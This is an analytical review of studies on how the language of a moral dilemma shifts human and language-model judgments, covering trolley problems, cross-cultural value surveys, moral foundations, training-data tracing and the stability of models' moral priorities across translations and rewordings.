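Most of this research compares a language learned at home with one learned in a classroom. Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, instead interviewed 103 Tanzanians whose native language was Chagga and who had learned Swahili informally. Participants heard about a man who saved five people from a wildebeest stampede. In one version he steered the animals towards a villager, and in the other he got an unsuspecting person to make a noise that attracted the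 animals. People who heard the stories in Swahili rated the man about 1.2 points more moral on a 10-point scale, and about a point braver, than people who heard them in Chagga.

This suggests that a language doesn't have to be learned in a classroom to produce the effect. However, nobody independently checked the translation, and the difference was no larger when the man used someone as bait. The participants also judged only men who had made the sacrifice. They might have judged a man who refused just as generously in Swahili, which would suggest leniency rather than a preference for better outcomes. Bialek and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two.

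### Why would a foreign language change the answer?

Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone, so people's judgements depend more on weighing harms against benefits. Geipel and colleagues tested this by asking their Chinese participants how distressing the dilemmas were. Average distress was lower in English (4.9 out of 7) than in Chinese (5.4). Distress fell in both dilemmas, but judgements changed only for the footbridge, and the fall in distress did not statistically account for that change. Participants also found the switch dilemma slightly more distressing than the footbridge, although the emotional explanation depends on the footbridge being more distressing.

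Geipel and colleagues propose instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to bring to mind, because people learn rules such as "do not kill" largely in their native language. In further scenarios, the researchers found that language affected judgements when the action broke a social or moral norm.

Bialek and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which people become less concerned about both rules and outcomes. They illustrate it with invented scores out of 10. In the footbridge case, the pull of the rule against harm is 10 and the pull of the better outcome is 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, the rule's advantage shrinks:

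native language: 10 − 8 = 2

foreign language: 7.5 − 6 = 1.5

In the switch case both concerns start at 8 and fall to 6, so neither gains an advantage. More people would then push the man in a foreign language even though they cared less about saving the five. We can't detect this from a yes-or-no answer to the footbridge dilemma. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, measured the two concerns separately using process dissociation, which compares dilemmas in which harming someone produces the better outcome with similar ones in which it does not.

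These explanations don't settle whether people give better answers in a foreign language. Some researchers take the effect as a sign of clearer thinking. In *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, Dias Costa (2026) argues that people instead fall back on the reason that is easiest to express. Saying that five deaths are worse than one takes few words, while explaining why nobody may use a person as a means takes many more. She also objects that treating "save the five" as the rational answer assumes that consequentialism is true, which is the point in dispute.

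Her second argument is stronger because it holds whatever causes the effect. The first is still largely untested. Dias Costa herself cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which manipulations of people's thinking, such as giving them a distracting task, had no reliable effect on their choices in sacrificial dilemmas. In the research by Costa and colleagues, 60% of people solved at least one of three logic problems in the foreign language, compared with 47% in their native language. That counts against any general claim that people think less well in a foreign language, but a logic test doesn't measure how well someone can explain a duty. Dias Costa proposes comparing the reasons given by people who make the same choice, to see whether they are thinner in the foreign language.

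### What would the same effect look like in a model?

A model with a similar effect would choose to push the man more often outside its main language, but would choose to throw the switch about as often. Suppose a model's main language is English, and in English it chooses to push the man in 20% of runs and to throw the switch in 80%. The table shows two ways these rates could change in another language.

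| Condition | Pushes the man | Throws the switch |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 80% |
| Other language, with a human-like effect | 33% | 80% |
| Other language, with 40% of answers random | 32% | 68% |

The footbridge results are almost identical, so only the switch case distinguishes a human-like effect from poor comprehension. A third dilemma, in which pushing the man would save nobody, would show whether a model had simply become more willing to approve of harm.

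Researchers could also copy the crossed design that Costa and colleagues used. If models show the foreign-language effect, a model trained mostly on English should push more often in Chinese, and one trained mostly on Chinese should push more often in English. If both pushed more often in Chinese, the cause would be something about Chinese, such as its culture or the translation, rather than the model's unfamiliarity with the language.

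The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man in English, so yes-or-no answers might not reveal a small change in its leaning. OpenAI's o3 sometimes endorsed it, so its answers could shift in either direction. Ratings would help with models that never endorse pushing. Among the Chinese speakers Geipel and colleagues tested, the average rating for pushing rose from 1.4 to 2.8 on a 7-point scale of permissibility.

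### Does a model have a native language?

The obvious candidate for a model's native language is the language that makes up most of its training text, which for many models is English. It could also be the language in which the model performs best, or the one in which it reasons by default. These are often the same, and the models in *One Model, Many Morals* generally performed best in English. But they can differ, as with Baidu's Ernie, which kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English.

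None of these makes a language native in the human sense. A child learns one language from family and friends and may learn another years later at school, whereas a model learns all its languages from text, often at the same time, and its skill varies across dozens of them. A model may be more like the Catalan–Spanish students, who showed no effect, than like a Korean student reading English. If a Chinese developer's model was trained on a lot of English text, even English might not be foreign to it, just as English seems not to be fully foreign to Swedes.

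Some explanations of the effect in people apply to models better than others. The emotional explanation depends on feelings that people attach to a language through experience, which have no clear equivalent in a model. The explanation based on norms is more plausible for models. If a developer trained a model to refuse harm mainly with English examples, its refusals might be weaker in other languages. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that moral training in English barely improved a model's accuracy in Vietnamese. Dias Costa's explanation could apply to a model that writes poorly in a language, and it predicts that the model's reasons in that language would be less developed and more often about outcomes.

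### ChatGPT and Claude beside bilingual speakers

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, compares ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Iranians who had answered moral dilemmas in earlier studies. These participants had answered in Persian, their native language, or in English or Arabic as a second language. The researchers suggest that AI systems and people using a second language might both favour utilitarian answers because they are emotionally distant from the dilemma.

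The footbridge results do not support this. Both models refused to push the man, whereas 37% of people answering in Persian and 35% of those answering in English would have pushed him. The people did not show the usual foreign-language effect either. In a different version that also allowed diverting the trolley, both models diverted it, while 27% of people still pushed the man. But the models did accept some sacrifices. Both approved of a hospital director taking his own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, and both disapproved when doing so would not save them.

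The study can't show whether language affects the models. The researchers write that they gave ChatGPT and Claude the exact questions that people had received, but their description of the method does not name the language, which could have been Persian, English or Arabic. They also report one answer per model for each question and do not compare prompt languages. A test of the foreign-language effect would need to prompt the same model in at least two languages, many times in each.

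### Leniency is not utilitarianism

Agarwal and colleagues and Khandelwal and colleagues both discuss the human effect, but their main measures can't detect it in models because they don't show which way a model leans. The much larger tests by Jin and colleagues and by Vida and colleagues contain no footbridge case. They use self-driving-car dilemmas, which are impersonal, and people show little or no foreign-language effect in impersonal dilemmas. Large differences between languages in those tests therefore probably have some other cause.

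The few results that come closer to the question are mostly the opposite of what the effect predicts. Qwen's reasons were more deontological in Hindi than in English, but they should have been more consequentialist if Hindi is a foreign language for Qwen. Claude launched fewer nuclear strikes in Japanese than in English, although a greater willingness to sacrifice people for a goal should have led to more. Neither result tests the effect directly.

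Leniency, like harshness, doesn't reveal a moral lean on its own. Greater leniency in Chinese therefore isn't necessarily a better match for the human effect, even though people also approve of pushing the man more often in a foreign language. Research on people can also confuse leniency with utilitarianism. In the Iranian data, 65% of people answering in Persian refused to meet a judge socially to gain an advantage in a court case, compared with 52% of those answering in English. The researchers call the English answers more utilitarian, but influencing a judge this way has no obvious benefit for society, and a utilitarian would worry about corrupting the courts.

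Ernie, the model with the largest shift towards leniency, also fits the human pattern badly. It was more forgiving when told to reason in Chinese, which is the best candidate for its native language.

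## Do the differences follow the cultures behind the training text?

The evidence so far suggests that differences in models' moral leanings follow the cultures behind the training text only loosely. Models answer moral questions differently in different languages, but their answers don't reliably move closer to the views of each language's speakers. They tend to match the views of Western publics best. The most promising evidence of a cultural influence comes from questions about bribery, tax evasion and similar conduct, but it depends on leaving Chinese out of the analysis. Most of the research measures how acceptable models rate certain acts or which values they endorse, so it is weak evidence of whether they lean consequentialist or deontological.

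### What the cultural explanation predicts

If the differences follow the cultures behind the training text, a model's answers in Polish should resemble the views of Poles, and more closely than its answers in other languages do. Without the comparison between languages, a model that gave the same answer in every language could seem to have absorbed the culture of any public that happened to agree with it.

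In an invented survey, people rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Speakers of language A average 8, and speakers of language B average 4. The table shows three ways a model might answer.

| Model's behaviour | Answer in A | Answer in B | Distance from A's speakers | Distance from B's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both languages | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Follows the speakers | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
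| Varies in the wrong direction | 7 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

All three models give answers close to those of the speakers of A, and two of them change their answer with the language, but only one behaves as the cultural explanation predicts. So a close match in one country is weak evidence for that explanation, and so is variation between languages. In the Moral Machine tests, for example, answers varied considerably between languages, but which languages produced similar answers depended on the model.

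### GPT-4o mini and two international surveys

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with respondents to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Both surveys ask how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The comparison used 13 acts that appear in both, including cheating on taxes, abortion, divorce, the death penalty and political violence.

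The researchers asked the model each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers. They used the surveys' own wording in each language, so bad translation is less of a worry than in most multilingual tests. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers accordingly. Canada's score, for instance, gives the English answers a weight of 77% and the French answers 23%.

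The model's answers differed between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they do in the surveys. Differences within each group were about the same as in the surveys or slightly larger.

The pattern varied by topic and was not uniformly Western. The model condemned tax cheating, bribe-taking, fare-dodging and false benefit claims in almost every language, and more strongly than people did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed within the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did and were generally more permissive.

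The paper contradicts itself about abortion, divorce and the other personal topics. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-Western countries. Another places its answers in the Western range and describes Western publics as more accepting, which would make the model more permissive than most non-Western publics. The second account is probably right, because the first relies on reading negative differences between people and the model as a sign of strictness, while the next paragraph reads them as a sign of permissiveness.

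Some of the poor fit outside the West comes from the method. The model has one set of answers per language, so Mexico, Chile and Peru all receive the same score, however much their people disagree. English answers make up 86% of Kenya's score, so it can't be very different from Britain's. If Kenyans and Britons hold opposite views on divorce, no model's English answers could match both.

The country-by-country comparison also uses only the model's answers in each country's own languages, so it can't show whether its answers in Polish are closer to Poles' views than its answers in German are, as the cultural explanation predicts.

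### Moral foundations in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models a questionnaire on the six moral foundations, with 36 statements to rate from 1 to 5. Each model completed it 100 times in each of eight languages. Aksoy treated English, French, Spanish and Russian as Western languages, and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as non-Western. Each cell gives the average for the Western languages first, then the average for the non-Western ones.

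| Model | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.67, 3.60 | 3.59, 3.81 | 3.47, 3.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.81, 3.24 | 3.58, 3.24 | 3.37, 3.06 |
| Mistral NeMo | 3.14, 2.68 | 3.26, 2.99 | 2.84, 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36, 2.67 | 3.43, 2.75 | 2.79, 2.60 |

*One Model, Many Morals* cites research that associates loyalty, authority and purity with several non-Western cultures. If the models had learned this difference, they should have scored higher on these three moral foundations in Arabic or Chinese than in English or French. They scored higher in English or French in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

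The models may just agree more readily with statements in Western languages. Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 scored higher in those languages on all six foundations, including care, equality and proportionality. Rating every statement higher by the same amount doesn't reveal a different set of priorities.

Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language rather than imposing English norms everywhere. The scores do vary by language, but that alone doesn't show adaptation. English scores were close to those in most other languages, and the largest gaps were between English and Spanish, which is hard to explain by cultural distance.

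Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages, leaving out Chinese and Farsi because too few people responded. When the languages were combined, GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority, but a combined average can match even if the model scores too high in one language and too low in another. In the separate comparisons, the models' scores were closest to people's in English and further from them in Arabic and Japanese. All four models are now old, and two are small.

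### Do speakers' values predict a model's decisions?

Farid and colleagues used regression to look for a link between moral values and the decisions of their 13 open-weight models. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result.

The first analysis tested whether the moral vocabulary of a scenario predicted the verdict, using 264,897 decisions about translated scenarios. In English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to find an act permissible when the scenario contained more words about care and fairness, and less likely when it contained more words about loyalty, authority and purity. It would be surprising if this pattern came separately from each of three such different cultures.

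In Hindi, by contrast, words about loyalty made a favourable verdict much more likely, and words about purity made it much less likely. The researchers think this partly reflects the importance of community in South Asia. But that explanation could fit many results, since they could have cited community values just as easily if words about authority had mattered most.

The second analysis is a better test because it used the values of real people. The speakers who judged the UniMoral dilemmas in each language had also completed a moral-foundations questionnaire. Farid and colleagues tested whether these people's values predicted the models' decisions about the same dilemmas. Five values in six languages make 30 possible links, of which four were statistically significant:

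- In English, a higher score for fairness made models less likely to choose the action.
- In Spanish, a higher score for fairness made them more likely to choose it.
- In Russian, authority had a negative effect and purity a positive one.

Arabic, Chinese and Hindi had no significant links, and care did not predict the models' decisions in any of the six languages. In 30 independent tests, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average, and four or more about 6% of the time. The four links may therefore be partly noise.

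This counts against the cultural explanation, but not very strongly, because the set of UniMoral dilemmas is small and people's values may not predict even their own decisions well. For example, someone who values loyalty might approve of lying to protect a friend but condemn lying to a friend. Running the same regression on the speakers' own decisions would show how strong a link to expect from a model that had fully absorbed their values.

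### Bribery, tax evasion and weak institutions

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a more specific explanation than "culture", which can cover almost any difference between languages. Where officials steal tax revenue, people may see tax evasion as less wrong than they would in a country where taxes pay for good schools. If their writing reflects this, a model might learn to be more lenient about tax evasion in their language.

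Powdthavee tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, in Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. The models rated how acceptable an act was, from 1 to 5, in three kinds of scenario. Explicit scenarios stated that an institution had failed. Ambiguous scenarios described the same situations without saying whether the institution had failed. Control scenarios concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend. For each scenario, Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of the average ratings in the nine languages.

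An earlier study with only explicit and control scenarios found no support for the idea. The average spread was 0.19 for the explicit scenarios and 0.20 for the controls, and language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

In the second study, ratings varied more between languages for the ambiguous scenarios than for the controls (p = 0.007). But the main comparison Powdthavee registered in advance was between ambiguous and explicit scenarios, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The shifts were also small. Across the ambiguous scenarios, the spread ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 on the five-point scale.

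Wider differences would support the cultural explanation only if they followed real differences between institutions. They did in scenarios about predatory officials or betrayal within an organisation, where models were less accepting in Danish and Japanese and more accepting in Hindi and Bengali. But ratings for favouring relatives over better-qualified candidates were very similar in every language.

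Powdthavee calculated how much the ratings differed between each of the 36 pairs of languages, then compared these differences with the gaps between the speakers' countries on indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. The correlation for ambiguous scenarios was only 0.16 and not significant (p = 0.21).

Without Chinese, it rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033). Chinese fitted badly because its ratings were almost identical to those in Danish, despite very different institutions, and far from those in Hindi, despite more similar ones. Powdthavee cites Haslett and colleagues, who found that models' moral answers in Mandarin are closer to Western opinion than to Chinese opinion, even when the developer is Chinese. Censorship may also have contributed, since DeepSeek was stricter in Mandarin than the Western models about the institutional scenarios but not about the controls.

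These explanations are reasonable, but Powdthavee excluded Chinese only after seeing the results. With nine languages, there are nine ways to leave one out, so the p-value understates the chance that one of them would look impressive. Powdthavee therefore treats the result as a hypothesis for future research. Explaining the Chinese exception by later training also weakens the general theory. If later training can make a model's Chinese answers Western, it could do the same in other languages, and their speakers' experience would then matter less.

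Hindi doesn't fit the corruption rankings very well either. Answers to Hindi prompts were consistently the most permissive in the institutional scenarios, although Bangladesh, the country used to represent Bengali, has the worst corruption score. Qwen's reasons also looked unusually deontological in Hindi, and a model that gave more weight to rules should be stricter about bribes. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they make it harder to believe that models have learned one distinctive morality from Hindi text.

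Powdthavee thinks that explicit mentions of corruption trigger the models' safety training, which produces similar answers in every language. A simpler possibility is that a model fills in the facts missing from an ambiguous scenario differently in each language. In Hindi, it might assume that an office will never issue a permit without a payment, while in Danish it might assume that waiting another week will be enough. Its moral principles could be the same in both languages. An explicit scenario supplies the missing facts, so the model has less to fill in.

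In that case, culture would still influence the model's beliefs about the world, but not its values. Researchers could check by asking the models, in each language, how likely the applicant is to get the permit without paying.

### Is naming a culture the same as using its language?

Instead of prompting a model in Korean, researchers sometimes tell it in English to answer as a native Korean speaker. If a prompt in Korean only indicated which culture to imitate, the English instruction should produce much the same answers.

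The differences do not follow the cultures behind the training text, at least for personal advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an online forum about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. The models answered in two ways for each of 12 languages. In one, the model read the question and replied in that language, and the researchers translated the reply into English. In the other, it read the original question and replied in English in the role of a native speaker of that language.

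The English replies in the role of a native speaker used more positive and friendly words, but they were less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. One question was about a boyfriend who answered every criticism by saying he didn't mean to. GPT-5.5's Korean reply suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship. Its English reply in the role of a Korean speaker suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

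The two methods also led to different decisions. When the models had to choose whether to confront someone, withdraw, or take a less direct approach such as mediation, playing a native speaker made them more likely to choose confrontation and less likely to choose the less direct approach.

Won and Hu did not compare the advice with answers from real speakers, so nobody knows which method came closer to Korean opinion. Translation may also explain part of the gap, because only the replies in Korean required translating both the question and the answer. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the English–Chinese experiment on reasoning language, in which models were also told to think as native speakers.

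A model's answer can reflect the culture associated with the prompt's language even when the prompt doesn't mention a culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) tested this with 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no clues about the user's country. Five open-weight models answered them in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated all the answers into English and had another model classify the culture each one reflected. That model usually chose the culture associated with the original language.

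This supports the first half of the cultural explanation, that models draw on different material in different languages, but it doesn't show that their values change. Someone who asks for business advice in Hindi probably lives in India, so mentioning Indian banks would reflect a sensible guess about the user rather than a moral position.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, came closer to testing the full prediction because they compared models' answers in two languages with the opinions of the same people. They told models to answer as each of 2,000 participants from an online survey in China, giving the person's gender, age, education and income. The questions covered subjects such as capitalism, foreign aid and traditional values. The researchers then repeated the test with Chinese prompts.

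Chinese prompts did not consistently improve the match. They improved it for most of the models on a question about whether rich people deserve better medical care, and for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 on a question about individualism. If a model's Chinese answers reflected the views of Chinese speakers, the improvement should have been more general.

However, the prompts already told the models to imagine being Chinese citizens, so the prompt language may have had little further effect. Accuracy was also a crude measure. On the question about medical care, Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for 99.9% of the low-income people it simulated. A different default answer could change its accuracy a great deal without making it any better at representing Chinese opinion.

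### Tracing answers to the training text

Surveys can show whether a model resembles a group of people, but not where the resemblance came from. To look for the source, Farid and colleagues used OLMo 2 32B, whose developer has published its training text. They searched this text with OLMoTrace for exact matches to phrases in the model's answers. They traced 33,424 answers, most in English and the rest in the other five languages.

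Only about 3% of the text in OLMo's English answers matched the training text word for word, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Most matches were in the middle of the reasoning, not in the final decision. Answers that agreed with the human labels had about as much matching text as those that did not. OLMo was therefore probably not reproducing memorised verdicts.

The matching documents were mostly in the same language as the answer. Among those with a web address, the same-language share was about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish, and the researchers report an even closer correspondence for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. Many documents also came from the corresponding part of the world. For example, Hindi answers mostly matched South Asian sources. However, the researchers couldn't identify the cultural origin of many of the documents matched to Arabic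 and Spanish answers.

This result is weak evidence for the cultural explanation, because most of it follows from how the search works. A phrase in Hindi can match only text that contains the same Hindi words, and most Hindi text comes from South Asia. A model that had learned all its morals from American websites would produce the same result if it wrote its answers in Hindi.

The search can also miss the text that influenced an answer. Suppose a model learns from an English essay that breaking a promise is acceptable in an emergency, and later expresses the idea in Hindi. The search would not find the essay, because the essay and the answer share no words. It might instead find a Hindi news report that shares a stock phrase with the answer. Some of the matches probably have nothing to do with ethics, since a sizeable share of those for Chinese answers came from StarCoder, a collection of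 computer code.

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment, but they still conclude that similar moral reasoning can develop from very different training text in each language. However, the similar reasons came from Qwen3.5 27B, while the matching documents came from the training text of OLMo 2. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that OLMo 2's reasons are similar across languages. OLMo 2 is also mainly an English model, so its Hindi or Arabic answers may depend on English text more than those of a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

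### What experiment would show a cause?

To answer this, researchers would have to change only the training text. They could train two models of the same size on the same English text and the same amount of Hindi, using Hindi by Indian writers for the first and American text translated into Hindi for the second. Both models would learn the language, but only the first model's training text would include much about how Indians judge right and wrong.

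If the cultural explanation is correct, the first model's Hindi answers should be closer to Indian survey responses than the second model's, and the gap should be smaller when both answer in English. If the two models gave similar answers in Hindi, the language itself or the models' skill in it would be a better explanation than the writers' culture.

The rest of the training would have to be identical, since preference training alone can change a model's moral reasons. The researchers should also train several copies of each model from different random starting points, to measure how much models differ when trained on the same text. To learn anything about consequentialist lean, they would need to ask both the models and Hindi speakers about cases such as the footbridge dilemma.

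Some existing comparisons use part of this design. Jain and Chopra tested Sarvam-M and Magistral, which two companies developed from the same Mistral model. Sarvam-M, which its developer adapted for India, gave its better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral gave its better answers in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Further training can therefore affect some languages more than others. But the researchers compared the quality of the advice, not its values, and the companies' training may have differed in many other ways.

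The experiment that trained Llama 3 8B on moral questions in one language at a time controlled the training better. But the correct answers were the same in every language, so training in Vietnamese could not have taught the model specifically Vietnamese values.

Training two large models from scratch would be expensive. A cheaper experiment could start with two copies of OLMo 2 and continue training one on text by Indian writers and the other on translated American text. A clear difference between their values would be strong evidence for the cultural explanation. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because both copies would already have been trained on the same English text, which might limit how far their values could diverge.

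## Does a model have a stable moral disposition beneath the variation?

Models may have fairly stable moral priorities, but there is little evidence that any model keeps the same consequentialist or deontological lean across languages. The strongest evidence for stability comes from an English–Chinese experiment, in which the language changed how harshly models judged people more than it changed which moral concerns counted in their judgments. How much of the variation comes from language is also uncertain, because few multilingual studies measured how much a model's answers change when researchers reword a question without changing its language.

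### Three possibilities

A model could have one moral disposition, with some noise in its answers. For example, it might endorse pushing the man off the footbridge about 20% of the time in every language, with small differences from test to test.

A model could instead have a separate moral disposition for each language. For example, it might endorse pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma 20% of the time in English and 50% in Hindi, and both rates would stay about the same if the dilemma were reworded or retranslated.

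A model may instead have no disposition beyond its response to each prompt. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich calls this the "eliminativist" reading. On this reading, models construct answers in context, and different prompts activate different kinds of reasoning. He treats a stable disposition as a hypothesis and says that his results cannot show which reading is correct.

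Comparing one English prompt with one Hindi prompt can't distinguish these possibilities, because the answers could differ under all three. Researchers have to split the variation into its sources:

answer = average lean + dilemma + language + wording + sampling

The dilemma term is how much more readily the model endorses harm in this dilemma than in others. The language and wording terms measure the effects of translating and rewording the dilemma, and the sampling term measures how much answers vary when the identical prompt is run again. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. A fuller version would include a term for combinations of factors, such as language and dilemma, since Hindi might make a model stricter about one dilemma and more lenient about another. If those effects cancelled out, the model's verdicts on individual dilemmas could flip without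 shifting its average.

| Possibility | Rewording within a language | Changing the language |
|---|---|---|
| One disposition with noise | Small effect | About the same as rewording |
| A separate disposition for each language | Small effect | Much larger than rewording |
| No disposition beyond each response | Large effect | About the same as rewording |

A model with a single, noisy moral disposition differs only in degree from a model with none. The dilemma term, which measures how much answers vary from one dilemma to another, provides a rough standard for telling them apart. If rewording a dilemma changes the model's answer as much as replacing it with a different dilemma, it is hard to say that the model has a view about either one.

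Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used more than 1.35 million trials to split one wording effect, the bias in models' yes-or-no answers, into stance, position, word and verdict. Huang also documents a model's behaviour changing while its listed name stayed the same, as GPT-4o's did in Himmelreich's tests, so results can also vary with the date of a test.

### When does an eight-point gap matter?

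Suppose two models judge 100 dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Both endorse the harm in 36 dilemmas in English and 44 in Hindi. Researchers then try four more English wordings.

| Model | Endorses the harm in English, by wording | Endorses it in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36%, 38%, 41%, 43%, 46% | 44% |
| B | 35%, 36%, 36%, 37%, 37% | 44% |

Model A's English answers span ten points, and the Hindi figure falls inside that range. The standard deviation of its English figures is about 4 points, so the difference between two randomly chosen wordings has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points (4 × √2). An eight-point gap between one English prompt and one Hindi prompt is therefore unsurprising.

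For model B, the spread is only two points, and the same calculation gives about 1.2 points. An eight-point gap is nearly seven times as large, so differences in English wording are very unlikely to explain it. But the one Hindi translation could be unusual, for example because it turned "should" into "must", so researchers would also need several Hindi versions.

Model A's gap could also be real. If researchers averaged five wordings in each language, and Hindi wordings varied as much as English ones, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 2.5 points (5.6 / √5). An eight-point gap between those averages would be hard to explain by wording alone.

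### Which studies measured the effect of rewording?

Jin and colleagues tested five paraphrases of each prompt in part of MultiTP, using Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer, Yoruba and Uyghur. At least four of the five paraphrases produced the same answer for 75.9% of the samples. Coin tosses between two answers would agree that often 37.5% of the time.

On average, the models gave the same answer to any two paraphrases 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. The larger model was more consistent. With two possible answers, at least three of the five paraphrases must always get the same one, so it means little that Jin and colleagues report higher consistency when only three have to match.

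Rewording the prompt within one language changed nearly one answer in five. This flip rate isn't directly comparable to the language differences in MultiTP, which are net shifts. A direct comparison would require knowing how often the model saved the larger group under each paraphrase, and that figure is missing. The test also left out the other 17 models.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison within English. It uses 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum as the English–Chinese experiment. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B chose among five verdicts, such as blaming the writer, the other person or nobody.

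| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a repeated run | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A small edit, such as removing a sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view from which the story is told | 24.3% |
| The order or position of the instructions | About 32% |

In the English–Chinese experiment, translating similar Reddit posts flipped about 18% of verdicts, more than small edits did here but less than changing the point of view did. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, and five possible verdicts leave more room for change than two. A translation also replaces every word, so it is closer to retelling a story than to removing a sentence. Freely retelling the posts in English might well flip as many verdicts as translating them into Chinese.

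Edits changed verdicts most often in cases where the model was already inconsistent on repeated runs, with correlations between the two ranging from 0.37 to 0.71. This fits the idea of one disposition with noise, because a model with a fixed threshold for blame should change its verdict most often in cases close to that threshold.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, come closest to the comparison needed in the invented example. They used the same measure of inconsistency for paraphrases and for translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The measure is 0 when a model gives the same probabilities to "support" and "oppose" each time, and about 0.46 when the model completely reverses its position. They conclude that models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent across both paraphrases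 and translations, and about as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people they tested.

That is evidence for one disposition, at least for opinions on public issues. But the result is an average, and consistency varied widely between topics. Llama 3 always took the same side on questions about women's rights, whereas its inconsistency on euthanasia was about 0.4, close to the maximum. Euthanasia is much more like the dilemmas that divide consequentialists and deontologists than women's rights is. The models tested, which also included GPT-4o, are now old.

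*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports the English–Chinese experiment on reasoning language. It didn't test paraphrases, but it used a second translation of the Reddit posts, which gives some idea of how much the wording matters. With the original translations, the models' rate of harsh verdicts was 5.6 percentage points lower when the posts and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. With Google Translate's versions, the gap was 2.6 points. Changing the translation moved the result by about 3 points, roughly the size of the smaller gap. That change wasn't statistically significant and could be chance, but it shows how hard it is to separate the effect of Chinese from the effect of a particular Chinese translation.

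### The same priorities with a different threshold

Li and colleagues nevertheless make a serious case for stability. They scored every story from −2 to +2 on each of the moral foundations, according to how far that concern guided the person telling it. They divided authority into family authority and institutional authority, which made seven concerns. For each model and each combination of languages, they then fitted a logistic regression:

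log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₇x₇

P is the chance of a harsh verdict, and each x is a story's score for one concern. Each coefficient from β₁ to β₇ shows how the verdict changes as the score for its concern rises. A negative coefficient for care, for instance, means the model judges people who acted out of care less harshly. Ordering the seven coefficients ranks the model's moral priorities. The intercept, β₀, sets how harsh the model's verdicts are in general.

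Ernie's verdicts on the English Reddit posts show how a model's threshold for a harsh verdict can change while its priorities stay nearly the same. When its reasoning switched from English to Chinese, its coefficient for care barely moved, from −0.76 to −0.75, but its intercept fell from 0.22 to −0.73. Those intercepts alone correspond to harsh verdicts 55% and 33% of the time, almost exactly Ernie's actual rates.

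Across models, the rankings in different language conditions had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. This would combine the first two possibilities, with shared priorities and a separate threshold for each language.

A correlation of 0.88 still leaves room for movement. With seven concerns, the rank correlation is

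ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (7 × 48),

where d is how many places each concern moves. If the first and second concerns swapped places, and so did the third and fourth and the fifth and sixth, the correlation would still be 0.89. (The changes that the paper lists for each model imply a slightly higher average, about 0.93.)

Care also makes a high correlation more likely. With English posts and English reasoning, its coefficient was between −0.76 and −1.14 in all nine models, while the coefficients for family authority were all between −0.15 and 0.26. Care would probably rank at the same end in any language and for any model. Correlating different models' rankings with each other would be a useful check. If Claude's ranking resembled Grok's as closely as it resembled its own in Chinese, the 0.88 would reflect the stories more than any one model's disposition.

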